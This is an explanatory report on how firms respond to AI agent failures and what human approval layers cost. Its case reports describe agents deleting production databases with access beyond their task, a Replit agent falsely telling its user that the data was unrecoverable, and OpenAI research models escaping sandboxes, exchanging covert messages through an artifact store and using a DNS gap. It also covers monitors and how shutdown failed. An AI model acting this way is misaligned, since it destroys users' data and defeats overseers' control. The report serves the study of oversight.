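# How Organizations Respond to AI Agent Errors, and What Approval Requirements Cost

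## Agents, approvals and the question of friction

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to choose actions and tools to carry them out, for example by running commands or editing records. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers and maintain their computer systems, and some of those agents have deleted data or taken services down. One response is to require more human approval before an agent acts, before its work goes live, or before staff may use it at all. These approvals may stop some harmful actions, but they take up the time and attention of both the people who give them and the people who wait for them. Staff who tire of the process may also turn to agents with weaker controls, or to agents their employer doesn't know about, leaving the firm less safe than before.

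### What an agent does that a chatbot does not

*Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) distinguishes agents, which act, from chatbots, which answer. It defines an agent as software that connects to a language model, runs a loop that turns the model's output into actions, and has tools that act on its surroundings, such as a command line, a file system or a browser. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop as planning, acting, observing the outcome and starting again. Because each outcome feeds into the next step, not even the person who set the task has a full list of the agent's actions in advance.

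Suppose a developer wants to know why bookings load slowly from a company's production (live) database. A chatbot can suggest a command, which the developer reads before deciding whether to run it. An agent with access to the database runs the command itself, reads the result and tries another if the problem persists. If one of those commands deletes the bookings, they are gone before anyone has read it.

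Something close to this happened on April 24, 2026 at PocketOS, a software platform for car rental companies. *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026) recounts that founder Jeremy Crane had given a routine task to an agent in the code editor Cursor, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was working in a staging environment, which is used for testing away from live customers, when it ran into login details that did not match. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at the company's infrastructure provider, using an access token (a kind of password for software) from a file unrelated to the task. This also deleted the production database and the backups. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an incident record with an AI-generated summary, puts the outage at 30 hours.

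### Three levels of approval

An approval layer is any point at which a person must say yes before an agent's action, a change or a deployment goes ahead. The three main levels each burden different people.

A permission prompt is a request, shown while an agent works, to approve one action. In Manual mode, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, according to the company's *Permission modes*. These stops take time from users who were hoping to save it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of another 115. One practitioner said, "Every 10 seconds I have to click something." Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 20.6% said they approve by default, and 33.6% said they had become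 less careful over time. Because people seldom overstate their own carelessness, practitioners are probably less careful than these answers suggest.

Reading approval requests carefully is also difficult. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) notes that the user has to pursue a goal with the agent while judging whether each of its steps is safe and what might follow from it. The prompt may give little help. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a setup script, which looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever code the script contains. The developer with the slow bookings page would see a line of code and have to work out unaided whether it touched the live database.

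Claude Code users now see fewer approval prompts because most interactive sessions start in auto mode, in which a second model reviews actions in the user's place. By default, that model blocks production deployments, and it also blocks merging code that no human has approved, which leaves those decisions to people.

The next level is the sign-off on a change before release. Suppose the agent writes a script that restructures the bookings table, and a database engineer has to read it before it runs on live data. The review takes the attention of an engineer who didn't choose to use an agent, while the developer and anyone else who needs the change have to wait. Agents can produce work faster than reviewers can read it. Reid and colleagues call the result oversight saturation and suggest that firms set a maximum load per reviewer and slow the agents down, or add reviewers, when the queue exceeds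 it.

At the broadest level, an organization must approve a tool before anyone may use it. Security, legal and compliance staff examine the agent while everyone else waits or does without. Reid and colleagues, who consulted people in industry, say that a consumer can just decide to use an agent, whereas a firm has to send it through risk and compliance functions, which slows adoption.

Approval friction is the time, effort and attention that an approval layer demands of the people who request approval and those who review the requests. The minutes spent are a poor measure of it on their own. A hundred prompts at three seconds each take only five minutes, but they interrupt someone a hundred times. A three-month wait for a tool interrupts nobody and may still do far more harm. Approval fatigue is a separate problem, in which reviewers scrutinize requests less as they pile up, until approval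 becomes a habit. Reviewers still have to click through each request, but the firm gets less protection.

An access limit, by contrast, is a technical restriction on what an agent can reach or change, and it requires no approval. In the PocketOS case, a permission prompt might have prevented the deletion if Crane had read it and understood what the command would do. Sign-off before release would probably not have helped, because the agent sent the deletion straight to the provider and released no change for a colleague to review. Tool clearance would have changed little, since the founder himself had chosen the tool. A token without permission to delete would have blocked the deletion without anyone having to review the command.

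Limiting an agent's access can also reduce the number of approvals it needs. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure of 84% fewer prompts in Claude Code when commands could run without approval inside a sandbox, a walled-off area of the machine. The safety of this approach depends on how well the sandbox isolates those commands, and someone has to configure it correctly.

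### Two ways around an approval

People who want to avoid approvals can do two quite different things, and discussions of AI at work often run them together.

Users can turn off or pre-answer the permission prompts in a tool that their firm has approved. Claude Code has a bypass mode for this, and users of other agents speak of "YOLO mode". *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found automatic approval in 80 of them. It attributes the choice to the hundreds of prompts that users would otherwise have had to answer in a session. Every report in the collection describes something going wrong, so the figure doesn't measure how often automatic approval ends badly. Auto mode is different because it replaces the human check with another one.

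Employees can also go outside the firm's tools altogether. Shadow AI is the use of AI at work that the employer has not approved or does not know about, and surveys find plenty of it. A shadow agent is an AI agent deployed at work without the employer's approval. Canale and Soulis describe two waves. In the first, employees pasted text into chatbots in a browser, where the firm's network controls could inspect the traffic. In the second, agents run on the employee's laptop with all of the employee's privileges. These agents are hard to find because the network shows only an encrypted connection, and an agent made of a few dozen lines of code has no installer for a software inventory to detect. When Canale and Soulis built ordinary programs that behaved just like agents but talked to a non-AI service, two simple behavior-based detection rules wrongly flagged every one. Anyone who quotes a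 count of shadow agents ought to explain how it dealt with these problems.

Switched-off checks don't show that shadow agents are common too, because the two avoid different levels of approval. Turning off prompts after the fiftieth click shows that a developer finds them tiresome. It doesn't show whether the same developer would get around tool clearance by opening a private account with another vendor and connecting it to the company's bookings. The effort and personal risk also differ: bypass mode is a setting that the vendor supplies, while a shadow agent may mean secretly breaking company policy.

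Switching off checks and using shadow agents may even be substitutes. If people can make an approved agent bearable by switching off its prompts, they have less reason to use an unapproved one, so a high rate of switched-off checks could accompany a low rate of shadow agents. Gusto, a payroll software company, is a small example. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), permission fatigue was pushing Gusto's engineers toward bypassing checks, and the company responded by adopting auto mode. This is a vendor's account of its own customer, so it deserves some caution. But the friction, avoidance and remedy all occurred within one approved tool, and the account mentions no shadow agents.

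The available numbers don't close the gap either. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in bypass mode. Some of those may run in isolated containers, where Anthropic tells people to use the mode. A vendor's session records also don't show whether an employer approved the tool.

The firm's options differ too. An administrator can disable bypass mode for everyone through Anthropic's managed settings, but has no such switch for an agent the firm doesn't know about. Once bypass mode is disabled, developers may put up with the prompts or switch to something else. Canale and Soulis write that blocking without visibility "only pushes usage to less visible channels". They give this as a reason for designing their detector to inform users rather than block them, but they do not measure the effect.

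Some behavior falls between the two categories. Interviewees in *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026), a study of critical infrastructure, described employees who used approved technology in ways that nobody had assessed. An example would be a developer who connects an approved coding agent to the production database without asking. A survey that counts such use as shadow AI will report more shadow AI than one that counts only unapproved tools.

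### The four links

The worry about approvals is a causal chain:

1. Errors lead to more approvals.
2. Approvals cost time and attention.
3. The cost drives people to unapproved use.
4. Unapproved use does more harm.

Confirming that errors lead to more approvals would require a dated failure, a new approval rule soon after it, and a stated reason connecting the two. For the Amazon outages that news reports linked to AI tools, that means looking for the rule as well as the outage. A comparison with similar firms that had no failure would be stronger evidence, because approvals might be increasing everywhere as agents spread. The link would look weak if firms mostly responded to failures with access limits and better backups. It may also hold at one level but not at another. For example, Anthropic made prompts for human approval rarer in 2026, the same year as the PocketOS deletion.

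Approvals almost certainly create friction, but evidence is needed on how much they create and on their catch rate, the share of harmful actions that a reviewer or an automated check stops. Reid and colleagues list measurements that would largely answer both questions within a single firm, including the age of the approval queue, the time a reviewer spends on each request, and the share of deliberately planted errors that reviewers find. If requests took seconds and scrutiny held steady through the day, the complaint about friction would be much weaker. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) describes the opposite possibility by comparing two imaginary guards, one that refers five actions a day to a human and one that refers five hundred. The second guard has more oversight but a worse outcome, because the human stops examining the requests. This result comes from a model and needs to be tested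 on people.

Most of the argument depends on the third link, which is also the hardest to establish. Good evidence would show friction rising for some people but not for comparable others, followed by a rise in unapproved use among the first group. The link would be weaker if unapproved use were just as common where approvals are light, or if it began before approvals were required. Ignorance of the rules would also weaken it, because people cannot be avoiding a procedure they have never heard of. Canale and Soulis consider the typical owner of a shadow agent to be a well-meaning employee who often does not know that a policy exists. People who do find approvals burdensome can also respond in other ways, such as switching off checks, complying but complaining, or giving up on the agent.

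Evidence for the second link can be mistaken for evidence for the third. Much of the research on friction concerns permission prompts, whereas people who use shadow agents avoid getting the tools cleared. Proof that prompts exhaust developers would therefore not strengthen the third link. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* provides more relevant evidence because it finds that delays in deploying approved tools sustained informal use, though this finding rests on what interviewees said.

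Testing the last link means comparing harm per task between approved and unapproved agents doing similar work. A list of disasters involving shadow agents would not be enough without a rough estimate of how many such agents ran without incident. Approved agents can't be assumed safe either, since the founder of PocketOS had deployed the agent that deleted the company's database.

### What each kind of evidence can show

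- Case reports can show that a firm added approvals after a failure and what reason it gave, but they favor dramatic failures and seldom reveal what would have happened otherwise.
- Research on bureaucratic rules can show whether organizations tend to answer failures with new rules and whether they ever remove them, though mostly in settings that had no AI agents.
- Formal models can work out the conditions under which another approval makes things worse, and cannot tell whether a given firm meets those conditions.
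- Controlled experiments can measure a catch rate, because the experimenter knows which actions were harmful, but participants have less at stake than an engineer with a live database.
- Field studies of older approval systems, in hospitals and software teams, can show how people behave under real workloads over months or years, and leave open how far the lesson carries over to agents.
- Usage records can show what people click at a scale no survey reaches, but not why they click it, and they stop at the edge of the vendor's own product.
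- Surveys and interviews can reach unapproved use that no log records and can ask about motives, at the price of relying on people to admit to breaking rules.
- Natural experiments, in which a tool becomes restricted for some people and not for others, come closest to testing whether restriction causes people to go elsewhere, though the restriction is often a ban or an outage and only rarely an extra approval.

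## Case reports: what firms did after agents failed

Amazon is the best-known example of a firm that added approvals in response to trouble with AI tools. There were two cases, one in its cloud business in December 2025 and one in its online store in March 2026. News coverage often treats them as one, but the evidence for the smaller case is much better.

### The Kiro interruption

Amazon's cloud computing arm, Amazon Web Services (AWS), has a tool called Cost Explorer that shows customers their spending. In mid-December 2025 it stopped working in mainland China. Four unnamed people told the Financial Times that the interruption lasted 13 hours. They said engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, to make changes, and the agent had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment". GeekWire, which covered both sides of the dispute that followed, also relayed a senior AWS employee's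 view that engineers had let the agent work without human intervention and that the trouble was "entirely foreseeable".

Rebuilding a faulty environment from scratch is a sensible way to repair a test system, but doing so on a live system takes the service down until the rebuild finishes.

In a rebuttal published on February 20, 2026, Amazon blamed user error, specifically a misconfigured role (a bundle of permissions), and argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It added that the interruption had affected one service in one of 39 regions, and that no customer had asked about it. Quinn (2026), a consultant on AWS costs and a regular critic of the company, disputes the one-in-39 figure in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, pointing out that Cost Explorer had failed for the whole of AWS's mainland China partition. The Financial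 Times had also reported a second incident. Amazon called the claim that it affected AWS "entirely false", but a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

The role gave Kiro permission to delete a live system, and the agent used it. Amazon doesn't deny in its rebuttal that Kiro made the change. For the first link, Amazon's response matters more than whether the user or the AI was to blame, and the evidence for that response comes from Amazon itself. The company says it introduced "numerous safeguards" and names one, "mandatory peer review for production access". Its account includes a dated failure, a new approval rule and a stated reason, and no other case here connects the three as clearly.

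Amazon's response is still weaker evidence than it looks. "Peer review for production access" could mean that a colleague approves every change to a live system, or that a colleague approves the decision to give someone access in the first place. Quinn takes it to mean reviews of AI-generated changes, which an engineer might face several times a day. Reviews of access grants might come up a few times a year and would work almost like an access limit. Amazon also named only one safeguard out of many. It presumably corrected the faulty role as well, which may have done more than the peer review to prevent a repeat.

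Quinn's main complaint is that Amazon had been laying off thousands of the people who might do the reviewing. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, reports cuts of roughly 14,000 corporate workers in October 2025 and another 16,000 in January 2026. Many of them were managers, and nobody has shown that AWS ran short of reviewers. But a rule that requires a second engineer for everything is a heavier burden when there are fewer engineers.

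### The retail outages and the 90-day reset

On March 5, 2026, Amazon's website and shopping app failed for about six hours. Shoppers couldn't check out, see prices or open their accounts. Amazon attributed the failure to a faulty software deployment. It was one of four high-severity incidents in a week, according to the Financial Times.

Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for the store's technical foundations, devoted the next weekly operations meeting, on March 10, to the outages. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* quotes the meeting's briefing note, which described a "trend of incidents" in recent months with a "high blast radius", meaning that one mistake spread widely. The note listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the characteristics of those incidents. Citing the note, the newspaper also reported that junior and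 mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to approve any AI-assisted change.

Business Insider, also working from internal documents, reported a broader response, a 90-day reset of the rules for changing critical code. NDTV repeats its main figures. The reset covered about 335 "Tier-1" systems, which can directly affect customers, and Treadwell described the measures as "temporary safety practices which will introduce controlled friction". Under the rules, according to Business Insider, two people reviewed each change, engineers had to document changes, and executives audited the changes their organizations had made.

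Only the two-person review is strictly an approval layer. Documentation takes time but doesn't require approval, and an audit examines changes after they are made.

Treadwell presented "controlled friction" as something Amazon was adding deliberately, though friction is usually discussed as an unwanted side effect of a check. If every change to a critical system takes longer, engineers will make fewer changes and have fewer chances to break the store. The outage rate could then fall even if the second reviewer never caught an error. Anyone crediting the reviewers with an improvement would need to know how many changes they sent back, as well as how many outages followed.

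### What Amazon denies

In another public correction on March 11, Amazon said that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon called "false" the claim that it had introduced new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools, and said the Financial Times had corrected some of its initial claims. According to Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Proceed with caution’*, Amazon specifically denied that junior and mid-level engineers need senior sign-off for AI-assisted changes.

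The two sides contradict each other on the sign-off rule. Treadwell may have proposed a rule that never took effect, or the newspaper may have misread the note. We can't tell without seeing the note, so the rule shouldn't count as evidence for the first link.

Amazon's denial and the account of the 90-day reset can both be true. Amazon denied adding approvals specifically for engineers working with AI tools, while the reset's rule that two people must review every change to 335 systems applies whether a person or an agent wrote the code. Amazon's correction doesn't mention the reset.

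The same is true of much of the argument about how far AI was to blame. Amazon counted one AI-related incident among the outages in a single week in March, while the briefing note described a pattern over months, which Roytburg dates back to the third quarter of 2025. There could have been several more AI-related incidents during the autumn and winter, or none. According to Roytburg, the Financial Times found from two versions of the note that someone had deleted the reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting. Perhaps a colleague pointed out that it was wrong, or someone worried about how it would read in a newspaper.

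Another possible explanation, unrelated to AI, is job cuts. Several Amazon engineers told the Financial Times that the cuts had left their units handling more urgent incidents each day. Amazon disputes that too.

The wiki incident, the only one in which Amazon accepts any AI involvement, is an awkward example of an agent acting without a human check. Roytburg quotes Amazon as saying that "an agent" inferred the advice, but an engineer read it and carried it out. A second reviewer might have known that the wiki was out of date, or might have consulted the same wiki.

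Still, the strongest argument for the reset is the reported finding that a single operator could make a far-reaching change without anyone checking it. Amazon partly conceded this when it said in its correction that its systems had let an engineering team's error spread further than it should have. If one person can take down checkout for every customer, it is reasonable to require a second person to review the change, and software firms did so long before AI agents existed. Adding a first reviewer also makes a much bigger difference than adding a fourth. But the finding supports technical limits equally well. For instance, Amazon could let a change reach only a small share of its servers until monitoring shows that nothing has broken. This would contain an operator's mistake even if two reviewers had missed it.

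### After the 90 days

If the reset began around the March 10 meeting, it was due to end in early June. Amazon does not appear to have said publicly whether it ended the rules on schedule, extended them or kept some of them, or whether outages fell. This is a large gap in the evidence because the burden of a temporary approval rule depends heavily on whether it really is temporary, a question that research on rule-making after failures examines directly.

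Amazon's later statements about its engineers don't mention the reset, but they suggest a different approach. On June 30, Hembree (2026), in *Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Fails*, reported that the company's top security engineer had argued that human review of AI breaks down with repetition. "Humans are not terribly consistent," the engineer said. In October, Terkowitz (2026), in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, announced a revised job guideline on behalf of the retail business that puts results above the choice of tools. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook*, reads the revision as a shift away from judging engineers by how much AI they use. If Amazon had been rewarding AI use for its own sake, the revision removes one source of risky changes without requiring approvals. But these statements come from different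 parts of a very large company, and they don't establish what became of the two-reviewer rule.

### Replit separates the databases

Replit sells an agent that builds software from plain-language instructions. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was using it to build an application when the agent deleted the live database, which held records on more than a thousand executives and companies. Lemkin had declared a code freeze and told the agent to change nothing without permission. This approval requirement existed only as an instruction in the conversation, and nothing in the system prevented the agent from acting without his approval.

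Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologized publicly and announced changes within days. The main change was to separate development databases from production databases automatically, so that an agent working on an unfinished application would no longer touch live data. Masad also pointed to easier restoration from backups, which mattered because the agent had wrongly told Lemkin that the data could not be recovered. He promised a planning mode in which users could discuss the code with the agent without letting it edit anything.

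None of this adds a permission prompt. Planning mode is arguably a form of approval, since the user decides when to leave it, but that is one decision per session rather than one per command. Replit also had a commercial reason to avoid prompts. Many of its customers use the product because they don't write code, and a customer who can't read a database command gains little from being asked to approve it.

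### OpenAI stops its training runs

The most extensive response came from OpenAI, after its research models broke out of their test environments. These experimental systems are a poor comparison for a coding agent at an insurance firm, but OpenAI has described its changes and their drawbacks in more detail than any of the other companies.

In July 2026, during internal tests of hacking ability, OpenAI's models evaded the controls isolating them and compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure. They also got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models were running with reduced safeguards so that the tests could measure their full abilities, and nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese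 news report on OpenAI's safety measures, adds that agents that should have had no contact with each other exchanged messages by leaving files in an internal service for storing software components, and that they reached the internet through the same service.

OpenAI first stopped all research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed the stopped workloads one at a time to decide which could safely resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) also discloses a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for the latest models the company intended to release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold. Meanwhile, the company built stronger sandboxes, cut risky workloads off from the internet and reduced the standing privileges in its research environment.

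OpenAI also expanded its automated monitoring. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token (a small unit of text) it produces and pass anything suspicious to more expensive automated investigators. These examine the model's actions and reasoning for signs of data theft, destruction or unauthorized access. If a critical boundary has probably failed, the system pages staff, who have 30 minutes to establish that it's a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

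Under this arrangement, the agent works without waiting for approval, and staff step in only when something looks wrong. This takes much less of their attention than an approval layer does, but a harmful action can happen before anyone sees it.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers. The company also says that meeting the new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Technical controls, like approval requirements, can slow work, and at OpenAI they held up research for weeks.

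The controls failed again on September 20. An agent in a training run was doing a search task using a stored copy of the web. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that the agent found a gap in the filtering of the domain name system, which translates web addresses into numerical ones, and used it to contact a public chatbot. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

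In this case, the automated detection worked and a human responded promptly, but there was no dependable way to stop the run. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 and added two independent layers of blocking. *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) reported the wider ban on internet access later that month. In *Control Room*, OpenAI has since described a central stop system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The system is also described as halting output if it breaks down itself.

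OpenAI has also moved toward something like an approval layer. On September 28, with the pause still in force, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, then set out three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving from one stage to the next, according to 日本時事新聞, and the company may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence falls short. An internal safety advisory group can examine these decisions, and a board committee oversees them.

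These approvals cover models and training runs. OpenAI doesn't ask people to approve the individual steps a model takes during training, and could hardly do so. 日本時事新聞 reports that the company used 10,000 agents together to solve the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics, and that training involves vast numbers of actions that nobody reviews one by one. For employees who use its coding agent, Codex, OpenAI requires by default an automated reviewer that picks out risky-looking actions and sends them back to the user to decide.

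### Banks tighten what agents can reach

Some firms changed their rules without having a failure of their own. Reuters' *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (2026) describes how several large and mid-sized American banks reacted to the Hugging Face incident. Several set up internal teams to examine their systems. According to unnamed banking and industry sources, banks are restricting the credentials they give agents, keeping passwords and records out of agents' reach, and separating agents from critical systems. They are also isolating test environments from daily operations, limiting how long an agent can keep working, and preparing backup plans in case they have to shut one down.

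Nobody in that account mentions a new human sign-off. Large banks probably already require some sign-offs, since they have elaborate procedures for approving technology, and a reporter asking about new controls might not hear about existing ones. One source said the incident had made banks more reluctant to adopt the latest models. If so, employees may be waiting longer for new tools, as they usually do when tools need clearance, even though the sources describe no new clearance step.

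### Sorting the responses

The table sorts the measures by how they work. "Automated checks" includes monitoring, and a dash means that the accounts name no such measure.

| Case | Approvals | Access limits | Isolation | Automated checks | Pauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, after December 2025 | Peer review for production access | – | – | – | – |
| Amazon's store, March 2026 | Two reviewers per change, as reported | – | – | – | – |
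| Replit, July 2025 | – | Planning mode without edits | Separate development and production databases | – | – |
| OpenAI, July to November 2026 | Safety reviews between stages | Fewer standing privileges | Stronger sandboxes, no internet during training | Monitoring, review of risky actions | August and September |
| US banks, November 2026 | – | Narrower credentials, limits on running time | Separation from critical systems | Better detection of harmful activity | – |

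Several measures fit none of the columns, including Amazon's documentation and audits, Replit's backups and the banks' shutdown plans.

Approvals were the main response only at Amazon, so these cases don't support the premise that firms mainly add approvals. OpenAI added some but put most of its effort into isolation and monitoring, and there is no clear sign that Replit or the banks added a new human sign-off. The weaker claim that errors sometimes lead to more approvals is well supported. AWS is a confirmed example and the retail reset is a probable one, although the role of AI errors in prompting the reset is disputed.

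One likely reason for the difference is the kind of failure. Amazon's engineers were changing live systems, and a colleague can read a proposed change before it goes out. OpenAI's models were finding ways out of their enclosure and would not have submitted these for review, so reviewers would have had nothing to approve or reject.

Speed probably matters too. A senior manager can impose a two-reviewer rule by sending a memo, whereas OpenAI still had a significant number of workloads on hold in August because rebuilding their environments took so long. Firms may start with approvals and replace them once engineers have built something better. If so, a snapshot taken a week after the outage would exaggerate how much they rely on people. Treadwell called Amazon's measures temporary, but nothing public confirms that Amazon later replaced them with something better.

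### Which responses become public

Part of the pattern could come from how each story reached the public. Amazon's retail rules came out through leaks, and employees are more likely to complain to a reporter about a second reviewer than about a corrected permission they never notice. Replit and OpenAI published their own accounts. A company that wants to reassure customers has good reason to talk about isolation and fast shutdowns, which sound like engineering, and less reason to discuss extra approval steps. Leaks therefore probably overstate the share of responses that involve approvals, while company announcements probably understate it, and five cases are too few to correct for these biases.

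The cases also lack a comparison group of firms that had no incident. Such a group would be hard to find because firms can change their controls in response to incidents elsewhere. The banks, for example, had no escape themselves but tightened their controls after reading about one elsewhere.

Some "AI outages" don't belong in the comparison because no agent made an error. In November 2026, failures hit an internal communications system at the US National Security Agency and services at Bank of America, Wells Fargo and JPMorgan Chase. Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation'*, traces them to botched security patches. AI tools had been finding software flaws faster than staff could safely fix them, and Bank of America had hired 1,000 contractors to help 3,000 employees with the patching. Including these failures would inflate the count of agent errors without showing how firms respond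 when agents fail.

Approval may be less useful when reviewers have many changes to check. Amit Shah, who runs the AI company InstaLILY, told Forlini that the person approving a patch "sees a recommendation, not the systems it touches". Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance said that staff don't always have time to test every update fully. Amazon's second reviewer could face the same problems if agents keep producing changes faster than people can study them. Amazon has not published how many changes its reviewers rejected during the 90 days, how long engineers waited for review, or whether any engineers found a way to avoid the wait.

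## Research on bureaucracy: why rules follow failures and whether they pile up

Amazon hasn't said whether its 90-day rules ended on time, but researchers have spent decades studying what organizations do with the rules they adopt after something goes wrong. Some count the rules in an archive year by year, and others follow companies for several years after a serious error. None of the organizations studied was dealing with AI agents, and few of the studies are specifically about approvals, so the findings apply to the first link only by analogy.

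### A century of rules at Stanford

In *The Dynamics of Rules* (2000), James March, Martin Schulz and Xueguang Zhou traced how Stanford University's written rules appeared, changed and disappeared from its founding in 1891 to 1987. They separated administrative rules, on matters such as budgets, buildings and staff, from academic rules, on matters such as degrees and teaching duties. Vakkuri's Finnish review of the book, *Organisaation sääntöjärjestelmän kehittyminen, esimerkkinä Stanfordin yliopisto* (2002), summarizes the main results.

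New administrative rules tended to follow problems that people at the university noticed and took seriously, such as falling public funding, tighter outside regulation and rising student numbers. Academic rules followed such pressures less closely, though changes in the law did produce more academic rules. This fits the first link only loosely, because that link is about mistakes, and rising student numbers are nobody's mistake.

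Stanford created more rules than it abolished, so its rulebook grew, although not exponentially. The number of rules had no direct connection to the university's size. The age of the "rule regime", the period under one set of rule-making arrangements, mattered more. One such regime began when Stanford adopted an administrative guide in 1961. During a regime, the people in charge regard their own rules as sensible and mostly leave them alone, but when a new regime begins, those in charge find new faults. If the same holds for companies, a newly formed AI governance committee will probably write many rules early on, whether or not an agent has just made an error.

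Using records from a large American research university, Schulz (1998) found in *Limits to bureaucratic growth* that the more rules the university already had, the fewer new ones it produced. Schulz was testing the idea that rules breed rules by creating exceptions and loopholes that call for more of them. If that were so, the university should have added rules faster as its rulebook grew.

Schulz's explanation is that existing rules absorb problems. Suppose that, after a bookings table is deleted, a company has a database engineer read every script that changes live data. When an agent next writes a bad script, a rule already covers that situation, so managers may ask why the engineer missed the error but have less reason to write a new rule. People make rules when they meet situations that look unfamiliar, and they meet fewer of these as rules cover more situations.

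This is good evidence against runaway growth, but the total number of rules can still rise while rule-making slows. A firm that adds ten rules this year, eight next year and six the year after, while dropping one a year, ends up with 21 more than it started with. The result may also not hold at other organizations. If Schulz's university is Stanford, as Schulz's part in the book suggests, the two studies aren't independent. Youn and Price (2009) found that American colleges created and changed more tenure and promotion rules between 1969 and 2002, so rule-making can speed up as well as slow down. And old rules can absorb new problems only if they fit them. Companies wrote most of their rules for live systems with human employees in mind, so agents could set off a burst of rule-making before any slowdown begins.

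Counting new rules also misses much of what happens to old ones. Osadchiy, in *The Dynamics of Formal Organization*, cites a study by Beck and Kieser of a German bank whose 246 personnel rules went through some 655 changes in 18 years, or about 36 a year. If a firm raises the number of reviewers a rule requires from one to two, a researcher would record a change but no new rule, though every engineer would notice the extra review. Agents can add to the burden even if no rule changes. If they triple the number of code changes awaiting review, the same rule requires three times as many reviews.

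### How long caution lasts

Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler (2015), in *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*, studied how organizations behave in the years after one bad failure, which the university studies can't show. They developed a theory from NASA's two space shuttle disasters, then tested it on all the pharmaceutical firms that introduced approved drugs in the United States from 1997 to 2004. Of these 146 firms, 48 had a serious error, according to UT Austin News' *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* (2016). Serious errors included withdrawing a drug for safety reasons and having to add a prominent boxed warning to its label.

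After a serious error, firms tested drugs more and published more articles on new clinical trials, while their patent applications fell significantly. Both effects then faded. The researchers call this pattern oscillation. A firm turns toward safety at the expense of innovation, then drifts back, which makes the next serious error more likely. Polidoro told UT Austin News that no data point in the sample supported the idea that a company can excel at safety and innovation at the same time.

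The shift toward testing fits the first link, though more testing isn't the same as more approvals, and regulators may have required some of the trials after a safety problem. The drop in patent applications is more interesting for the second link, because it suggests that caution after an error reduces other work, even at firms with large research budgets. However, firms in trouble may also have had less money for research, which would lower patent applications even if the firms had become no more cautious.

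The Becker's Hospital Review article *After catastrophic failure, why don't some organizations learn?* reports Polidoro's explanation of why caution fades. Outside pressure eases as the press and the public move on. After a quiet period, managers come to believe they have solved the problem, just as new products and cost cuts start to look urgent. Staff turnover and new executives also make organizations forget.

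Liu and Triantis, in *A Dynamic Model on Organizational Learning and Forgetting based on “Serious” Errors*, turned this account into a simulation. In their model, a serious error pushes a firm's attention to safety up toward a target level. Attention then erodes in proportion to how much of it remains. If no further error occurs, the attention left after time *t* is

A(t) = A₀ e^(−t/T)

where A₀ is the level just after the error and T is the erosion time. With an erosion time of one year, 37% of the attention would remain after a year and about 14% after two. The firm's knowledge of how to avoid errors follows its attention with a delay, and as knowledge drains away, the chance of another error rises. One consequence is a little perverse: firms that take safety seriously have fewer errors, and so gain less of the knowledge that comes from failure.

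The one-year figure is only an illustration. Liu and Triantis built the model from earlier theories and added no new data. The published summaries of the drug study also give no estimate of how quickly caution fades. The shuttles *Challenger* and *Columbia* were lost 17 years apart, but two accidents can't establish the length of a cycle. A claim that post-incident controls last six months, or five years, would need other evidence.

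A rule may also stay in force longer than people stay cautious. The Stanford record suggests that rules often outlive the problems that prompted them, while the study of drug firms suggests that safety efforts lose energy over time. If both hold at a software company, its engineers could still be waiting for a second reviewer years after the reviewers stopped looking closely. But neither study measured how attentively people applied a rule as it aged, and a firm that loses interest in safety may be just as likely to abolish the rule.

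### Learning, blame and the law

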